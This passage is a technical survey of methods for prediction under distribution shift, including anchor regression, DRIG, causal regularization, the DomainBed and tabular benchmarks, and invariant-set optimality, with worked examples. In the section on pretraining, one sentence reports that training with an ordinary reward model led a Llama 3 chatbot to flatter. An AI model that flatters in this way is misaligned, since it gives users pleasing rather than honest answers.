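As γ grows, the anchor regression slope moves away from the causal slope and approaches 2, where the risk is constant. In a similar example, Rothenhäusler and colleagues found that the causal slope did worse than both least squares and anchor regression at every shift size. Bühlmann uses the term "diluted form of causality" for solutions that, like the slope of 2, are stable under the observed kind of shift but need not be causal effects.

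Their test on real data used 17,379 hourly counts of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. The features were temperature, felt temperature, humidity and wind speed, and each day was a separate value of the anchor. They trained on four of five consecutive blocks of time and computed the mean squared error for each day of the fifth. With γ near 2, the 90% quantile of these daily errors was about 10% lower than with least squares. Large γ reduced the error on the worst days and slightly increased it on the easy ones, as the theorem suggests. But they picked the best γ using the test data, so the 10% figure is optimistic.

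### Shifts in variance

When the environment is the anchor, anchor regression responds only to differences in means between environments. Suppose the developer can't observe A and knows only which of two equally large hospitals each patient came from. In the first hospital A is always 0, and in the second it has mean 0 and variance 2. Pooling the hospitals gives A a variance of 1, as before. But the mean residual is zero in both hospitals at any slope, so the penalty is zero too, and anchor regression returns a slope of 1.5 for every γ.

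Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, propose distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG), which compares risks instead of mean residuals. It requires a reference environment, labeled 0, and solves

minimize over b: R₀(b) + γ · Σ ω_e [R_e(b) − R₀(b)],

where R_e is the squared error in environment e and the weights ω_e add up to 1. At γ = 0 this is least squares on the reference environment, and at γ = 1 it is least squares on the pooled data. The name refers to the limit of large γ, where the gradient of the risk, averaged over the environments, equals the gradient in the reference environment.

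The risks in the two hospitals differ by 2(1 − b)². With equal weights, the DRIG objective becomes γ(1 − b)² + (2 − b)², the same as in the worked example, so γ = 4 gives the slope of 1.2 that anchor regression did not produce. Group DRO with the hospitals as groups would give 1.33, the best slope for the second hospital, because it guards only against mixtures of the training environments.

The guarantee resembles the one for anchor regression. In DRIG's linear causal model, the environments differ only in the noise terms of the equations, which include any shifts. Let S_e be the matrix of second moments (mean squares and mean products) of the noise in environment e. Shen and colleagues prove that DRIG minimizes the worst-case risk over all target noise v with

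E[vvᵀ] ≼ S₀ + γ · Σ ω_e (S_e − S₀).

The shifts may act on the features, the label or the hidden variables. DRIG and anchor regression have the same objective if only the means differ between environments and the anchor is zero in the reference environment. Otherwise, DRIG can protect against shifts in more directions. According to Shen and colleagues, with two environments, anchor regression protects against shifts in at most two directions, while DRIG protects against shifts in all directions if the second environment perturbs every variable.

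The method needs a reference environment whose noise has the smallest second moments in every direction. The developer can check this in the data, because it holds exactly when the second moments of the features and the label are ordered the same way. An untreated control group will often qualify in a laboratory experiment. A group of hospitals may have no such reference, since one may have more varied ages and another more varied blood pressures. Shen and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough, in which the environments split into one set with small shifts and another with sufficiently stronger ones.

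They also compare the methods in two small models with one feature and known distributions. When the shifts act only on the feature, DRIG with γ = 5 has a lower error than the causal slope under small and moderate shifts. When the shifts also act on the label, the causal slope's error grows with the size of the shift, and DRIG clearly outperforms all the other methods. Because the distributions are known, these comparisons leave out estimation error. The target shifts also follow the pattern of the training shifts.

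### Censored and ordered outcomes

Squared error doesn't suit every label. A hospital may know only that a patient was still alive when a study ended, which makes the survival time censored, or it may record a disease as mild, moderate or severe. For such labels, Kook, Sick and Bühlmann (2021), in *Distributional Anchor Regression*, predict the whole distribution of the label and minimize

average negative log-likelihood + ξ · average of (P_A r)².

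Here r is the score residual, the derivative of a case's log-likelihood with respect to an extra intercept, evaluated at zero. In linear regression with normal noise of constant variance, r is the ordinary residual divided by the standard deviation of the noise, and the method reduces to anchor regression with ξ = (γ − 1)/2.

For survival times under a proportional hazards model, the score residual is the number of events observed for a patient (0 or 1) minus the cumulative hazard the model predicts up to the end of that patient's follow-up. A patient who dies when the predicted cumulative hazard is 0.3 has a residual of 0.7, and one who is still alive at the end of follow-up, when it is 1.2, has a residual of −1.2. The penalty grows if one hospital has more deaths than the model predicts and another has fewer.

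The worst-case theorem doesn't apply to this extension. Kook and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large ξ, the mean score residual is the same for any value an intervention gives the anchor, provided the mean residual is linear in the anchor. That condition always holds for a categorical anchor. The result doesn't cover the variance or other features of the residuals' distribution. The method doesn't identify the causal coefficients, even when the anchor is a valid instrumental variable.

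They tested the method on median house prices in 506 census tracts around Boston. They used the town as the anchor and repeatedly trained on 91 towns to predict prices in the one left out. Up to a certain strength, the penalty improved predictions for Beacon Hill, Back Bay and the North End, where prices were hardest to predict. It worsened predictions for most other towns. In the linear model, a mild penalty noticeably reduced the worst loss with little increase in loss elsewhere.

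### Robustness without a causal model

Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, drop both the reference environment and the linear causal model. They need only two environments with finite second moments. The predictor is still linear in its coefficients, but its inputs can include nonlinear functions of the features. The method works as follows:

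1. Write the squared errors in the two environments as R₁(b) and R₂(b). Their difference is a quadratic function of b.
2. Find the coefficients b* at which the gradient of this difference is zero.
3. The difference may rise in some directions away from b* and fall in others. Reverse the falling directions and drop the constant, so that the result D⁺(b) is zero at b* and never negative.
4. Minimize ½[R₁(b) + R₂(b)] + (γ/2) · D⁺(b).

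At γ = 0 this is least squares with equal weight on each environment, and as γ grows the solution approaches b*. In the two-hospital example b* is 1, and γ = 3 gives the slope of 1.2.

Berarducci and colleagues prove that the objective equals the worst-case risk over every distribution whose second moments stay below a bound. The bound is the average of the two training environments' second moments plus γ/2 times a matrix that represents D⁺. The proof doesn't need a causal model because the squared error of a linear predictor depends only on second moments. But without a causal model, the theorem gives no reason to expect that a real hospital's distribution will be in the set. In anchor regression and DRIG, the causal model provides that reason, at least for shifts of the kind seen in training.

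The set can leave out a training environment. Suppose label noise is unrelated to the features and gives the causal coefficients a squared error of 1 in the first of two training environments and 4 in the second. Then b* equals the causal coefficients, and D⁺ is zero at b*. The formula therefore gives b* a worst-case risk of 2.5 at every γ, although its risk in the second environment is 4. DRIG avoids this problem if the first environment can serve as its reference. With equal weights, its set includes both environments once γ reaches 2.

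The limit b* is causal only under further conditions. The mean of the label given its causal parents must be linear and the same in every environment. The average product of each feature with the causal residual must also stay the same, and the environments must differ enough in every feature direction. One simulation breaks these conditions by shifting the label directly. The causal coefficients are 1 and 0, but the method's coefficients approach 0.44 and −0.92 because a feature affected by the label helps predict the label under such shifts.

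In another simulation, separate interventions shift two features, and the method approaches the causal coefficients. Anchor regression with the environment as its anchor does not approach them, because requiring equal mean residuals in two environments gives only one equation for two unknown coefficients.

The evidence from real data is mixed. Berarducci and colleagues predicted the activity of one gene from nine others in human retinal cells. They trained on 11,485 control cells and 1,120 cells with an intervention on one of four predictor genes, and tested on 417 other interventions. Least squares had lower error than causal regularization in about 75% of these test environments. When they trained on only 100 cells from each environment, causal regularization had lower error in about 77%.

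A method designed for the worst case does not have to win in most environments, so the first result counts less against causal regularization than it seems to. Most of the differences were small, and the larger gains from causal regularization came in a minority of environments, including some where least squares had very large errors. The small-sample result is harder to attribute to robustness, because least squares estimates are noisy with so few cells, and a penalty unrelated to the environments, such as ridge, might also have helped.

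They also applied the method to the light tunnel, the laboratory device with known causes, using 1,378 pairs of environments. In the 857 pairs where cross-validation chose a positive γ, the method found an average of 3.19 of the five direct causes and left out 68% of the other variables. Least squares found 3.23 and left out 64%. This is a modest gain in telling direct causes from other variables, and the test didn't measure prediction under a shift.

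### When the assumptions fail

Anchor regression can extrapolate because it assumes linearity. If doubling a shift doubles its effect on the residual, the effects of larger shifts can be predicted from small ones in the training data. A drug whose effect levels off at high doses violates this assumption. Rothenhäusler and colleagues propose replacing bᵀX with a nonlinear function in the same objective, and Bühlmann has adapted the idea to boosting, but they say that the shifts this guards against are harder to describe. They conjecture that it behaves much like the linear method. Causal regularization allows the true relationships to be nonlinear, but with nonlinear functions of X as inputs, its guarantee concerns quantities such as the second moments of X², for which few experts could name a plausible limit.

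The anchor must also be exogenous, meaning that the features, the label and the hidden variables don't affect it. A calendar date meets this requirement, but the ward doesn't if doctors assign patients to wards according to how ill they are. Suppose that Y = X + N and that the supposed anchor is an effect of the label, A = Y + N′, with X, N and N′ independent and of variance 1. Least squares finds the correct slope of 1, and its risk is 1 however much X varies. Anchor regression gives a slope of 1.5 at γ = 4, and the slope approaches 2 as γ grows. At γ = 4 its risk is 1.25 in training and 2 if the variance of X rises to 4, so it is less robust to this shift than least squares.

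In practice, developers may have to use anchors that are only roughly exogenous. In a study of gene activity in 13 human tissues, Rothenhäusler and colleagues used anchors that included summary factors computed partly from the same data, which they say are not strictly exogenous. Ranking genes by how well their coefficients held up as γ varied still produced lists that agreed better across tissues than the lasso's. That test was about which genes matter, however, and prediction across tissues remained poor. A lasso model explained 37% of the variance on average within a tissue and none in another tissue.

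None of these guarantees covers shifts in directions in which the training data never moved, and a larger γ can make such shifts more harmful. In the first worked example, the anchor moves only X. If the mean of H rises by 3 in the target while A keeps its training variance, the risk is 2.75 for least squares, 6.44 for anchor regression with γ = 4, and 10 for the causal slope.

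## The case for training one model on all features

Every method described so far accepts higher risk on the training distribution in return for protection against distribution shift. Skeptics think this is usually a bad trade. They point to large comparisons on real data in which a well-tuned ordinary model, trained on every available feature, did as well as the specialized methods in new environments, and often better.

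### The DomainBed benchmark

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for learning from several environments, but had tested them on different datasets, with different networks and different ways of choosing the settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed. The first version compared ERM with eight other methods, including group DRO and IRM, on seven image datasets that each contain several environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one environment at a time, trained on the rest, and tried 20 random settings per method. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

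A developer without target data also needs a way to choose among the 20 settings, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies one. They compared three ways of choosing. The first uses validation data from the training environments, which makes sense if the target resembles them. The second leaves out each training environment in turn and picks the settings that do best on the one left out. The third uses validation data from the held-out environment. They don't consider this a valid test, but it indicates how much accuracy could improve with better selection. The table shows percentage accuracy in the held-out environments, averaged over the seven datasets.

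| Method | Validation on training environments | Leaving out each training environment | Validation on the held-out environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| Best of the other six | 67.2 | 64.7 | 69.4 |

No method beat ERM by more than one point, whichever way Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings. A later version with 14 methods gave the same result. ERM also beat the best published figures on the four datasets where they made that comparison, scoring 67.5% against 65.5% on pictures of household objects, for example. They suspect that a larger network, strong image augmentation and careful tuning explain this. They add that their results don't refute the earlier work, since the other methods might gain from the same techniques.

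In Colored MNIST, the link between color and label changes between environments, whereas in the other six datasets the environment changes what the images look like but probably not how they relate to the label. With validation data from the held-out environment, IRM reached 70.2% on Colored MNIST and ERM reached 58.5%. On the other six datasets, ERM was ahead by 1.8 points on average. IRM therefore did much better on the kind of shift it was designed for, but only with validation data that a developer wouldn't have. With validation data from the training environments, IRM scored 51.8% on Colored MNIST and ERM scored 52.0%.

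### Causal features against all features

DomainBed can't show whether causal features generalize better, because nobody can sort pixels into causes and effects of a label. Nastl and Hardt therefore used tables with named columns, such as age, education and blood pressure. They took 14 of their 16 tasks from TableShift, a benchmark of tabular data with naturally occurring shifts, and two from earlier work. The tasks include predicting income, voting, hospital readmission and diabetes. Each task has separate environments, which in the diabetes task are racial groups.

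They consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner to classify the features of each task. In the diabetes task this gave the following groups:

- Causal features almost certainly affect the label, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for. Examples are education, sex and having smoked in the past.
- Arguably causal features include all of the causal ones, plus those with a plausible but uncertain effect and those where the effect may run both ways. Obesity can lead to diabetes, for example, but insulin treatment can also lead to weight gain.
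- Anti-causal features are almost certainly effects of the label, such as high blood pressure and heart disease.

Of the 25 features for diabetes, four are causal and 17 arguably causal. Of the 7,491 features for hospital mortality, five are causal and 1,445 arguably causal.

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees, a strong standard method for tabular data), several kinds of neural network, and robust methods such as group DRO. They tried 50 settings per method and chose the one with the highest accuracy on validation data from the training environments. They trained 42,000 models for the main results.

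On all 16 tasks, models using all features had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, both on new cases from the training environments (in domain) and on cases from held-out environments (out of domain). Models using the arguably causal features did at least as well on every task as those using only the causal features.

The drop in accuracy from the training domains to new ones, which invariance is supposed to reduce, was significantly smaller with all features than with causal features on seven tasks. Causal features had the smaller drop only on hospital mortality, where the models just predicted the more common label. The drops were modest on the four tasks that Nastl and Hardt plot in detail: roughly 4 to 5 percentage points for diabetes, 1 to 2 for unemployment, 2 to 6 for hospital mortality and 2 to 8 for income.

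Five of the tasks have anti-causal features. On their own, these features predicted no better than a constant guess in domain, and on two tasks they did extremely badly out of domain. The most surprising result is that adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved out-of-domain accuracy on all five tasks.

Methods that search for invariance or for causes didn't support the causal view either. Eight tasks had enough training environments to run IRM, risk extrapolation and three related methods, and none of the five methods beat an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned features on only one of six tasks. A classic causal discovery algorithm returned features on four of 14 tasks, but it identified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is more plausibly an effect.

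Nastl and Hardt may have misclassified some features, so they trained another 468,000 models to check. They removed each causal feature in turn, added each remaining feature to the arguably causal ones, and tried 500 random subsets of features per task. A subset clearly beat the full set in only one task, ASSISTments, where the label is whether a student answers a question correctly. The better subsets all left out the skill that the question tests, which is about as clear a cause as any in the study, so this exception doesn't support the causal view. The random subsets are a thorough check for tables with few features but not for those with many, since 500 draws cover only a tiny fraction of the possible subsets of 7,491 features.

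The results give a developer with a table like these a strong reason to use every column. They are weaker evidence about the theory. On seven of the tasks, models with causal features essentially predicted the more common label for everybody, so the full set was being compared with models that had learned almost nothing. The arguably causal features are a fairer comparison, and the full set's drop was indistinguishable from theirs on 15 of 16 tasks. Nastl and Hardt stress that their results don't contradict any theorem. The guarantee for causal coefficients assumes that the table includes every causal parent, that the label's mechanism is the same everywhere, and that the features may shift by any amount. They doubt that these assumptions hold in practice. For example, smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee, but much less so in California.

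They also suggest a reason why using all features might be right: if every environment is a reweighting of every other with positive weights, the classifier with the lowest error in one has the lowest error in all. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, or if the features determine the label exactly, but it is false in general. In the two-feature example, the distribution with p = 0.1 is a positive reweighting of the one with p = 0.9, but the best rule at p = 0.9 follows the shortcut and the best rule at p = 0.1 does the opposite. The features in a large table may come close to determining the label, which would explain why more columns help.

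### Hidden confounders and their proxies

Reddy and colleagues (ICLR 2026) instead attribute the success of ordinary models, and of non-causal features, to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between environments. In data on who receives food stamps, for example, a state's economic policy may affect both household income and eligibility, but no column records the policy. The relation between income and food stamps then differs from state to state, even though income is a causal feature.

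A small linear model shows how a non-causal feature can help. Let U be the hidden confounder, and let

X = U + N, Y = X − 2U, Z = U + M.

X is a cause of Y, while Z is only a proxy for U and has no effect on Y. All variables have mean zero, N has variance 1, and M has variance 0.25. The variance of U is 3 in training and 12 in the target.

| Predictor | Squared error in training | Squared error in the target |
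|---|---|---|
| Causal coefficient: guess X | 12.00 | 48.00 |
| Regression on X: guess −0.5X | 3.00 | 5.25 |
| Regression on X and Z: guess 0.625X − 1.5Z | 0.75 | 0.89 |

The causal coefficient predicts worst in both places because it ignores U. Regression on X predicts better, even though its coefficient has the wrong sign for the causal effect. Adding the proxy nearly removes the problem. Reddy and colleagues ran a similar simulation in which Y rises with X inside every environment, but a model trained on the pooled data predicts that Y falls as X rises. IRM, risk extrapolation and group DRO also got the direction wrong. Giving the model summary statistics of each environment's features, or a proxy for the confounder, corrected the error.

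But a proxy is safe only while its relationship to the confounder holds, and it becomes a shortcut when that relationship changes. If Z is recorded three units too high in the target, the third predictor's error rises from 0.75 to 21.00 even when U keeps its training variance, while the error of regression on X alone stays at 3.00.

### The decomposition of predictive information

Reddy and colleagues make the general argument with mutual information. I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and it is zero when the two are independent. Let E be the environment, φ the model's representation of the features, and Ŷ its prediction. Then

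I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) − I(φ; Y | Ŷ) + ½[I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | φ)] + ½[I(φ; E) − I(φ; E | Y)].

The first term, called conditional informativeness, is the information the representation contains about the label within an environment. The second term, the residual, is information about the label that the representation contains but the prediction doesn't use. The first bracket is label shift minus concept shift. The second bracket is the shift in the representation minus the shift that remains among cases with the same label.

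The prediction depends only on φ, so I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y) − I(φ; Y | Ŷ). By the chain rule for mutual information, I(φ; Y) equals I(φ; Y | E) plus either the first or the second bracket, and the formula averages these two expressions.

Reddy and colleagues next claim that both brackets vanish, leaving only the first two terms, if a hidden confounder affects the features and the label, and if the features are either all causes of the label or all effects of it. They conclude that a developer should learn the relationships specific to each environment instead of looking for one invariant relationship.

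The proof of this step fails because it relies on the causal graph to show that one bracket can't be negative and the other can't be positive. The two brackets are always equal, so both would have to be zero, and the graph doesn't guarantee that. For example, if the features reveal which hospital a patient is in, and hospitals differ in how common the disease is, then knowing the hospital adds no information beyond the features. Concept shift is therefore zero while label shift is positive, which makes the first bracket positive too. The full decomposition is still correct, but it holds for any data and can't by itself show that a confounder explains anything.

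Their measurements are also hard to interpret. They found all four kinds of shift in eight TableShift datasets and took this as a sign of hidden confounding, but environments that change several mechanisms at once would produce the same pattern. In seven of the eight, the estimated concept shift is about 2, but a yes-or-no label carries at most 1 bit of information, so the estimates must be badly wrong.

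### How much the extra features add

The accuracy figures don't depend on these estimates. Reddy and colleagues tuned three methods on five datasets, using validation data from the training environments. The table gives out-of-domain accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Plain network | Group DRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission | 61.75 | 57.60 | 50.85 |
| Food stamps | 82.00 | 81.41 | 78.01 |
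| Diabetes | 83.22 | 82.90 | 43.48 |
| Income | 81.46 | 80.16 | 60.20 |
| Unemployment | 96.04 | 96.10 | 94.84 |
| Average | 80.89 | 79.64 | 65.48 |

Group DRO is close to the plain network on every task except readmission. IRM's poor average mostly reflects failed training. On diabetes, its accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 32 points. On food stamps, income and unemployment, every run of a task had exactly the same accuracy, which suggests that the networks predicted the same label for everyone. The 15-point gap is a good reason not to use IRM on such data, but it doesn't reliably measure how much invariance itself reduces accuracy.

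A second comparison varied the features, using the groups that Nastl and Hardt defined. It averaged results over five random settings per method, without tuning. According to the text, it covered the same five datasets plus one on public health coverage, although a caption gives the total as eight.

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.92 | 76.72 | 77.00 |
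| Plain network | 69.70 | 73.84 | 73.29 |
| Group DRO | 69.61 | 73.49 | 72.28 |

For boosted trees, going from causal to all features adds 7.1 points out of domain. The arguably causal features, many of which may well be causes, account for 6.8 of those points, and the remaining features add only 0.3. The network and group DRO did slightly worse with all features than with the arguably causal ones. These figures show that a very strict choice of causes discards a lot of useful information. They provide little support for the claim that proxies and other non-causal features account for the gain.

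The WhyShift study by Liu and co-authors (2023) is better evidence that missing variables matter. It found that changes in P(Y | X) are the most common kind of shift in its tabular datasets, although much of the methods research focuses on changes in P(X). As Reddy and colleagues report, it also suggests collecting additional features that make P(Y | X) more stable, because this improved out-of-domain accuracy. That advice should appeal to both camps, since a developer who finds and records the confounder gets a more accurate and more invariant model.

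### Why a penalty can make things worse

Some researchers accept that specialized methods do badly on these benchmarks but attribute this to how the methods work. The error in a new environment is the training error plus the gap between the two, and most methods add a penalty to shrink the gap. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) hypothesizes that the penalty also raises the training error, which hurts performance in both old and new environments. It proposes minimizing the penalty only among models with the lowest achievable training error.

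This is sensible if many models fit the training data equally well and some are more invariant than others. It can't help when the shortcut improves the fit. In the two-feature example, a strict version of the constraint would exclude the reliable rule before the penalty had any effect.

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) make a related argument in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*. A predictor that is optimal in every environment must at least be optimal in all the training environments, and its representation must keep all the information in the stable part of the input. Specialized methods focus on further conditions that would guarantee success, such as an invariant representation, but nobody can verify these conditions with only a few environments. A method that pursues them may discard stable information and so violate the minimum requirements.

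This would also explain why ensembles do well. Vuong and colleagues note that combining several models, or averaging a network's parameters over the course of training, has beaten ERM by a large margin on image benchmarks where the invariance methods haven't. They argue that such averaging encourages the model to keep the stable information. The skeptics therefore advise training the best model available, which isn't necessarily plain ERM.

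The argument depends on an assumption that favors ordinary training. In the causal graph Vuong and colleagues use, the shortcut adds no information about the label once the stable part of the input is known, so a predictor that uses only the stable part can be optimal in every environment. In the two-feature example, the shortcut does add information, so no rule is optimal at every p.

### Larger networks and pretraining

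If better models do better everywhere, larger networks pretrained on more data might make special methods unnecessary. In the two-feature example, suppose that pretraining helps a network recognize the animal's shape, so that the reliable feature is right in 95% of cases instead of 80%. Following it then gives a training error of 0.05, less than the shortcut's 0.10, so ERM chooses the reliable rule without any penalty or group labels. More training data with p = 0.9, without better recognition of the shape, would still leave the shortcut with the lower error.

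DomainBed's results are consistent with this account but don't test it, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz changed the augmentation and tuning as well as fine-tuning a larger pretrained network than most earlier studies had used on the same datasets. Pretraining also makes the results harder to interpret. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the standard protocol doesn't explicitly address the use of pretrained weights, although the test environment is supposed to be unseen. If a network has already learned from thousands of sketches, holding out the sketches from fine-tuning doesn't test how it performs on a new kind of image.

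Pretraining hasn't removed strong shortcuts. ERM still failed on most blond men when Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned an image network, and training with an ordinary reward model still led a Llama 3 chatbot to flatter. Tabular data offer little evidence that large networks solve the problem, because the best model in the comparison by Reddy and colleagues was boosted trees, which involve no pretraining. None of these studies varied only the amount of pretraining, so they don't show how much less a developer needs special methods as models grow.

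### Benchmarks that don't punish shortcuts

Models that do better in domain usually do better out of domain too. Miller and co-authors reported in 2021 that the two accuracies were strongly correlated across many image models and many shifts. The untuned results from Reddy and colleagues show the same pattern on tabular data. Across five methods with three sets of features each, the correlation is 0.94. It falls to 0.76 when IRM and risk extrapolation, which did badly everywhere, are excluded. Where such a correlation holds, a developer can pick the model with the best accuracy on the training distribution.

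But the correlation depends on the shift. In the two-feature example, a model can follow the shortcut in a share w of the cases where the features disagree, and the reliable feature in the rest. Its accuracy is then 0.8 + 0.1w in training and 0.8 + (p − 0.8)w in the target. Across models with different w, target accuracy rises with training accuracy if p is above 0.8, giving a correlation of 1, and falls if p is below 0.8, giving a correlation of −1.

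Salaudeen and co-authors (2025) use this to criticize the benchmarks, arguing that many contain no shift under which using shortcuts hurts accuracy, so they can't show whether removing shortcuts helps. A strong positive correlation between the two accuracies suggests that a benchmark has this flaw. On this view, ERM wins in DomainBed because six of its seven datasets don't test what the invariance methods are for. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also had doubts about the datasets, writing that somebody who wants to classify cartoons would in reality collect a few labeled cartoons.

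An earlier experiment with Colored MNIST supports the objection. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) adds a fourth environment to the usual three. A wide gap between the worst and the typical environment remained when the added environment had a weaker correlation between color and label in the same direction, but most of the gap closed when the correlation was reversed. Similarly, in the two-feature example, ERM relies on the shortcut when trained on equal amounts of data at p = 0.9 and p = 0.8. Adding a third environment at p = 0.7 produces a tie between the features, while adding one at p = 0.2 instead makes ERM rely on the reliable feature. Including a reversed environment in training can therefore make ERM look robust on a benchmark.

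If the shifts that occur naturally in hospital records, surveys and photographs rarely hurt models that rely on shortcuts, then benchmarks built from those shifts are realistic and the developer should trust their results, which weakens the objection. Nastl and Hardt say that those who recommend causal methods bear the burden of proof and should provide real datasets on which the methods succeed. This is fair for ordinary shifts between states or demographic groups, which most of their tasks contain.

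The case for using all features is less convincing when shifts are severe. A drop of 8 points, about the largest in the four tasks that Nastl and Hardt plot, corresponds in the two-feature example to a fall in p from 0.90 to 0.82, where the shortcut rule is still slightly better than the reliable rule. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, causal features also perform better only once the shift is strong. Moreover, a test in one held-out environment measures the risk on only one member of the target family, and the risk on another could be much higher.

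Nastl and Hardt name two tasks where a causal method might be worthwhile. One is predicting deaths from pneumonia among people outside the hospital, using records of hospital patients. The other is predicting deaths in a hospital that has changed its clinical information system. In both, a developer can tell in advance that something that shaped the training records will be different or absent in the target.

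## When an invariant set of features gives the smallest worst-case risk

Suppose a developer expects a severe shift and knows an invariant set of features, meaning that the label's conditional distribution given those features is the same in every environment. Whether predicting from only those features gives the smallest worst-case risk depends on how the other features can change.

### When everything else can change

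*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) proves the main result in favor of invariance. Let S be an invariant set, and let f_S be the predictor that returns the mean label given the features in S. The target family contains every distribution that has the same P(Y | X_S) as the training data and meets a technical condition on densities. No predictor has a smaller worst-case squared error on this family than f_S.

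Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, extend the result to other losses, such as the log loss for binary labels. Their proof is short:

1. Take any member Q of the family and any rival predictor g, which may use all the features.
2. Build a distribution Q′ in which the label and the features in S behave as under Q, but the other features are independent of them. P(Y | X_S) hasn't changed, so Q′ also belongs to the family.
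3. Under Q′ the other features are pure noise. At any fixed values of them, g is a function of the features in S, and f_S is the best such function. Therefore R(g; Q′) ≥ R(f_S; Q′) = R(f_S; Q).

So for every distribution in the family, there is another on which the risk of g is at least as high as the risk of f_S on the first. Unlike the constant-risk argument for the unconfounded distribution, this proof allows the risk of f_S to vary across the family.

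Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also describe a case in which regression on the invariant set has a lower average error in new environments than regression on all features in the pooled data. The label depends linearly on the features in the invariant set, and one further feature is a multiple of the label plus noise, with a different random multiple in each environment. The invariant set has the lower average error if the multiples have mean zero, or if their mean isn't zero but they vary enough.

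The main theorem doesn't help a developer choose between invariant sets, because the family of distributions it covers depends on the set. In the two-feature example, the theorem applies to both the reliable feature and the empty set, which is invariant because half the labels are positive at every p. Predicting probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 from the reliable feature is optimal if that feature's relationship to the label doesn't change. Always predicting 0.5 is optimal if the family includes every distribution with balanced labels, even those on which the reliable feature is always wrong. The theorem also can't show that either predictor is optimal when p stays between 0.85 and 0.95, because both families contain many distributions that won't occur.

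### Interventions on the features

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, define the family without reference to the predictor. They start from a structural causal model and a set of interventions on the features, and the family contains every distribution those interventions can produce. The label follows

Y = f(X) + noise,

where a hidden confounder H may influence both the features and the noise. Causal regression uses f as its predictor. It remains valid under any intervention on the features, since its error is the noise, which such interventions don't affect.

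Whether f also has the smallest worst-case risk depends on the interventions. If one of them makes the features independent of H, no predictor has lower risk than f on the resulting distribution, so the constant-risk argument applies. The intervention needn't push the features to extreme values. In the worked example for anchor regression, X = A + H and Y = X + H, and X has variance 2 in training. Replacing X with a variable that is independent of H and has the same variance leaves the risk of the causal slope of 1 at 1.00, but raises the risk of least squares from 0.50 to 1.50.

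If the interventions change the size of A only by a bounded amount, X still carries information about H, so causal regression need not be optimal. Christiansen and colleagues point this out, and the earlier comparison with anchor regression also showed it.

Even where f is optimal, the developer has to learn it from training data. Suppose that X lies between 0 and 1 in training and f(x) = x there. A function that continues in a straight line above 1 fits the training data as well as one that stays at 1. If an intervention sets X to 5, the first predicts 5 and the second predicts 1, and the developer cannot tell which is right from any amount of data in the original range.

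Christiansen and colleagues therefore ask when a single predictor is close to worst-case optimal under every model that fits the training distribution. They show that such a predictor requires strong assumptions about f if interventions move the features outside their training range. Their method, NILE, assumes that f extends linearly beyond that range and uses an exogenous variable to separate the effect of the features from that of the confounder. They regard data augmentation, such as rotating or recoloring images, as a way to widen the training range.

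### More stable information can make the worst case worse

Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria's coin example showed that the intervention predictor need not have the smallest worst-case risk. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) shows that it can even do worse than a similar predictor that leaves out some of the stable features (those whose mechanisms can't change).

In their counterexample, the label affects a mutable feature and a stable feature, and the mutable feature also affects the stable one. Suppose, for example, that 10% of patients have a disease and that hospitals use two test kits. The good kit gives the right result in 90% of cases, and the useless kit gives a random result. The choice of kit is the mutable feature, because each hospital can decide which patients get which kit. The test result is the stable feature, because the kits work the same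 way everywhere.

The intervention predictor treats the kit as if somebody had assigned it without regard to the disease. It gives a disease probability of 0.50 after a positive result from the good kit, 0.01 after a negative one, and 0.10 whenever the hospital used the useless kit. The table compares its Brier score with that of a predictor that uses no features.

| How the hospital assigns kits | Intervention predictor | Always predict 0.10 |
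|---|---|---|
| At random, half of each | 0.072 | 0.090 |
| Good kit for healthy patients only | 0.104 | 0.090 |
| Useless kit for everyone | 0.090 | 0.090 |

In the second hospital, every patient with the useless kit has the disease, but the intervention predictor gives those patients a probability of only 0.10. It also raises the probability for some healthy patients to 0.50. In the third hospital, the features contain no information about the disease, so no predictor can do better than the constant prediction. The constant prediction has the same risk in every hospital, so its worst-case risk is the smallest possible. A developer who compared the two predictors only on data from the first hospital would choose the intervention predictor, which has a larger worst-case risk.

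Liu and colleagues prove that using the whole stable set is optimal among intervention predictors if the graph meets one condition. If the label directly affects a mutable feature, it must not also directly affect a feature downstream of that one, unless the downstream feature is mutable too. The test example violates this condition because the disease affects the test result, which is downstream of the kit. The condition holds exactly when the intervention predictor reduces to an ordinary conditional mean, which is one of the two cases in which Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria had already found it optimal.

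When the condition fails, Liu and colleagues estimate the worst-case risk of each subset of stable features directly. They train a neural network to choose values of the mutable features, given their causes, that maximize the predictor's error. A deterministic rule is enough because, for each combination of causes, some value of the mutable features gives the largest error, and randomizing among values can't increase it. The developer then picks the subset with the smallest estimated worst-case risk.

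Testing every subset is slow, but many subsets give the same predictor. If two subsets share features that make their other features uninformative about the label, only one of the two needs testing. In a graph that consists mostly of a few long chains, this reduces the number of tests from exponential to polynomial in the number of features.

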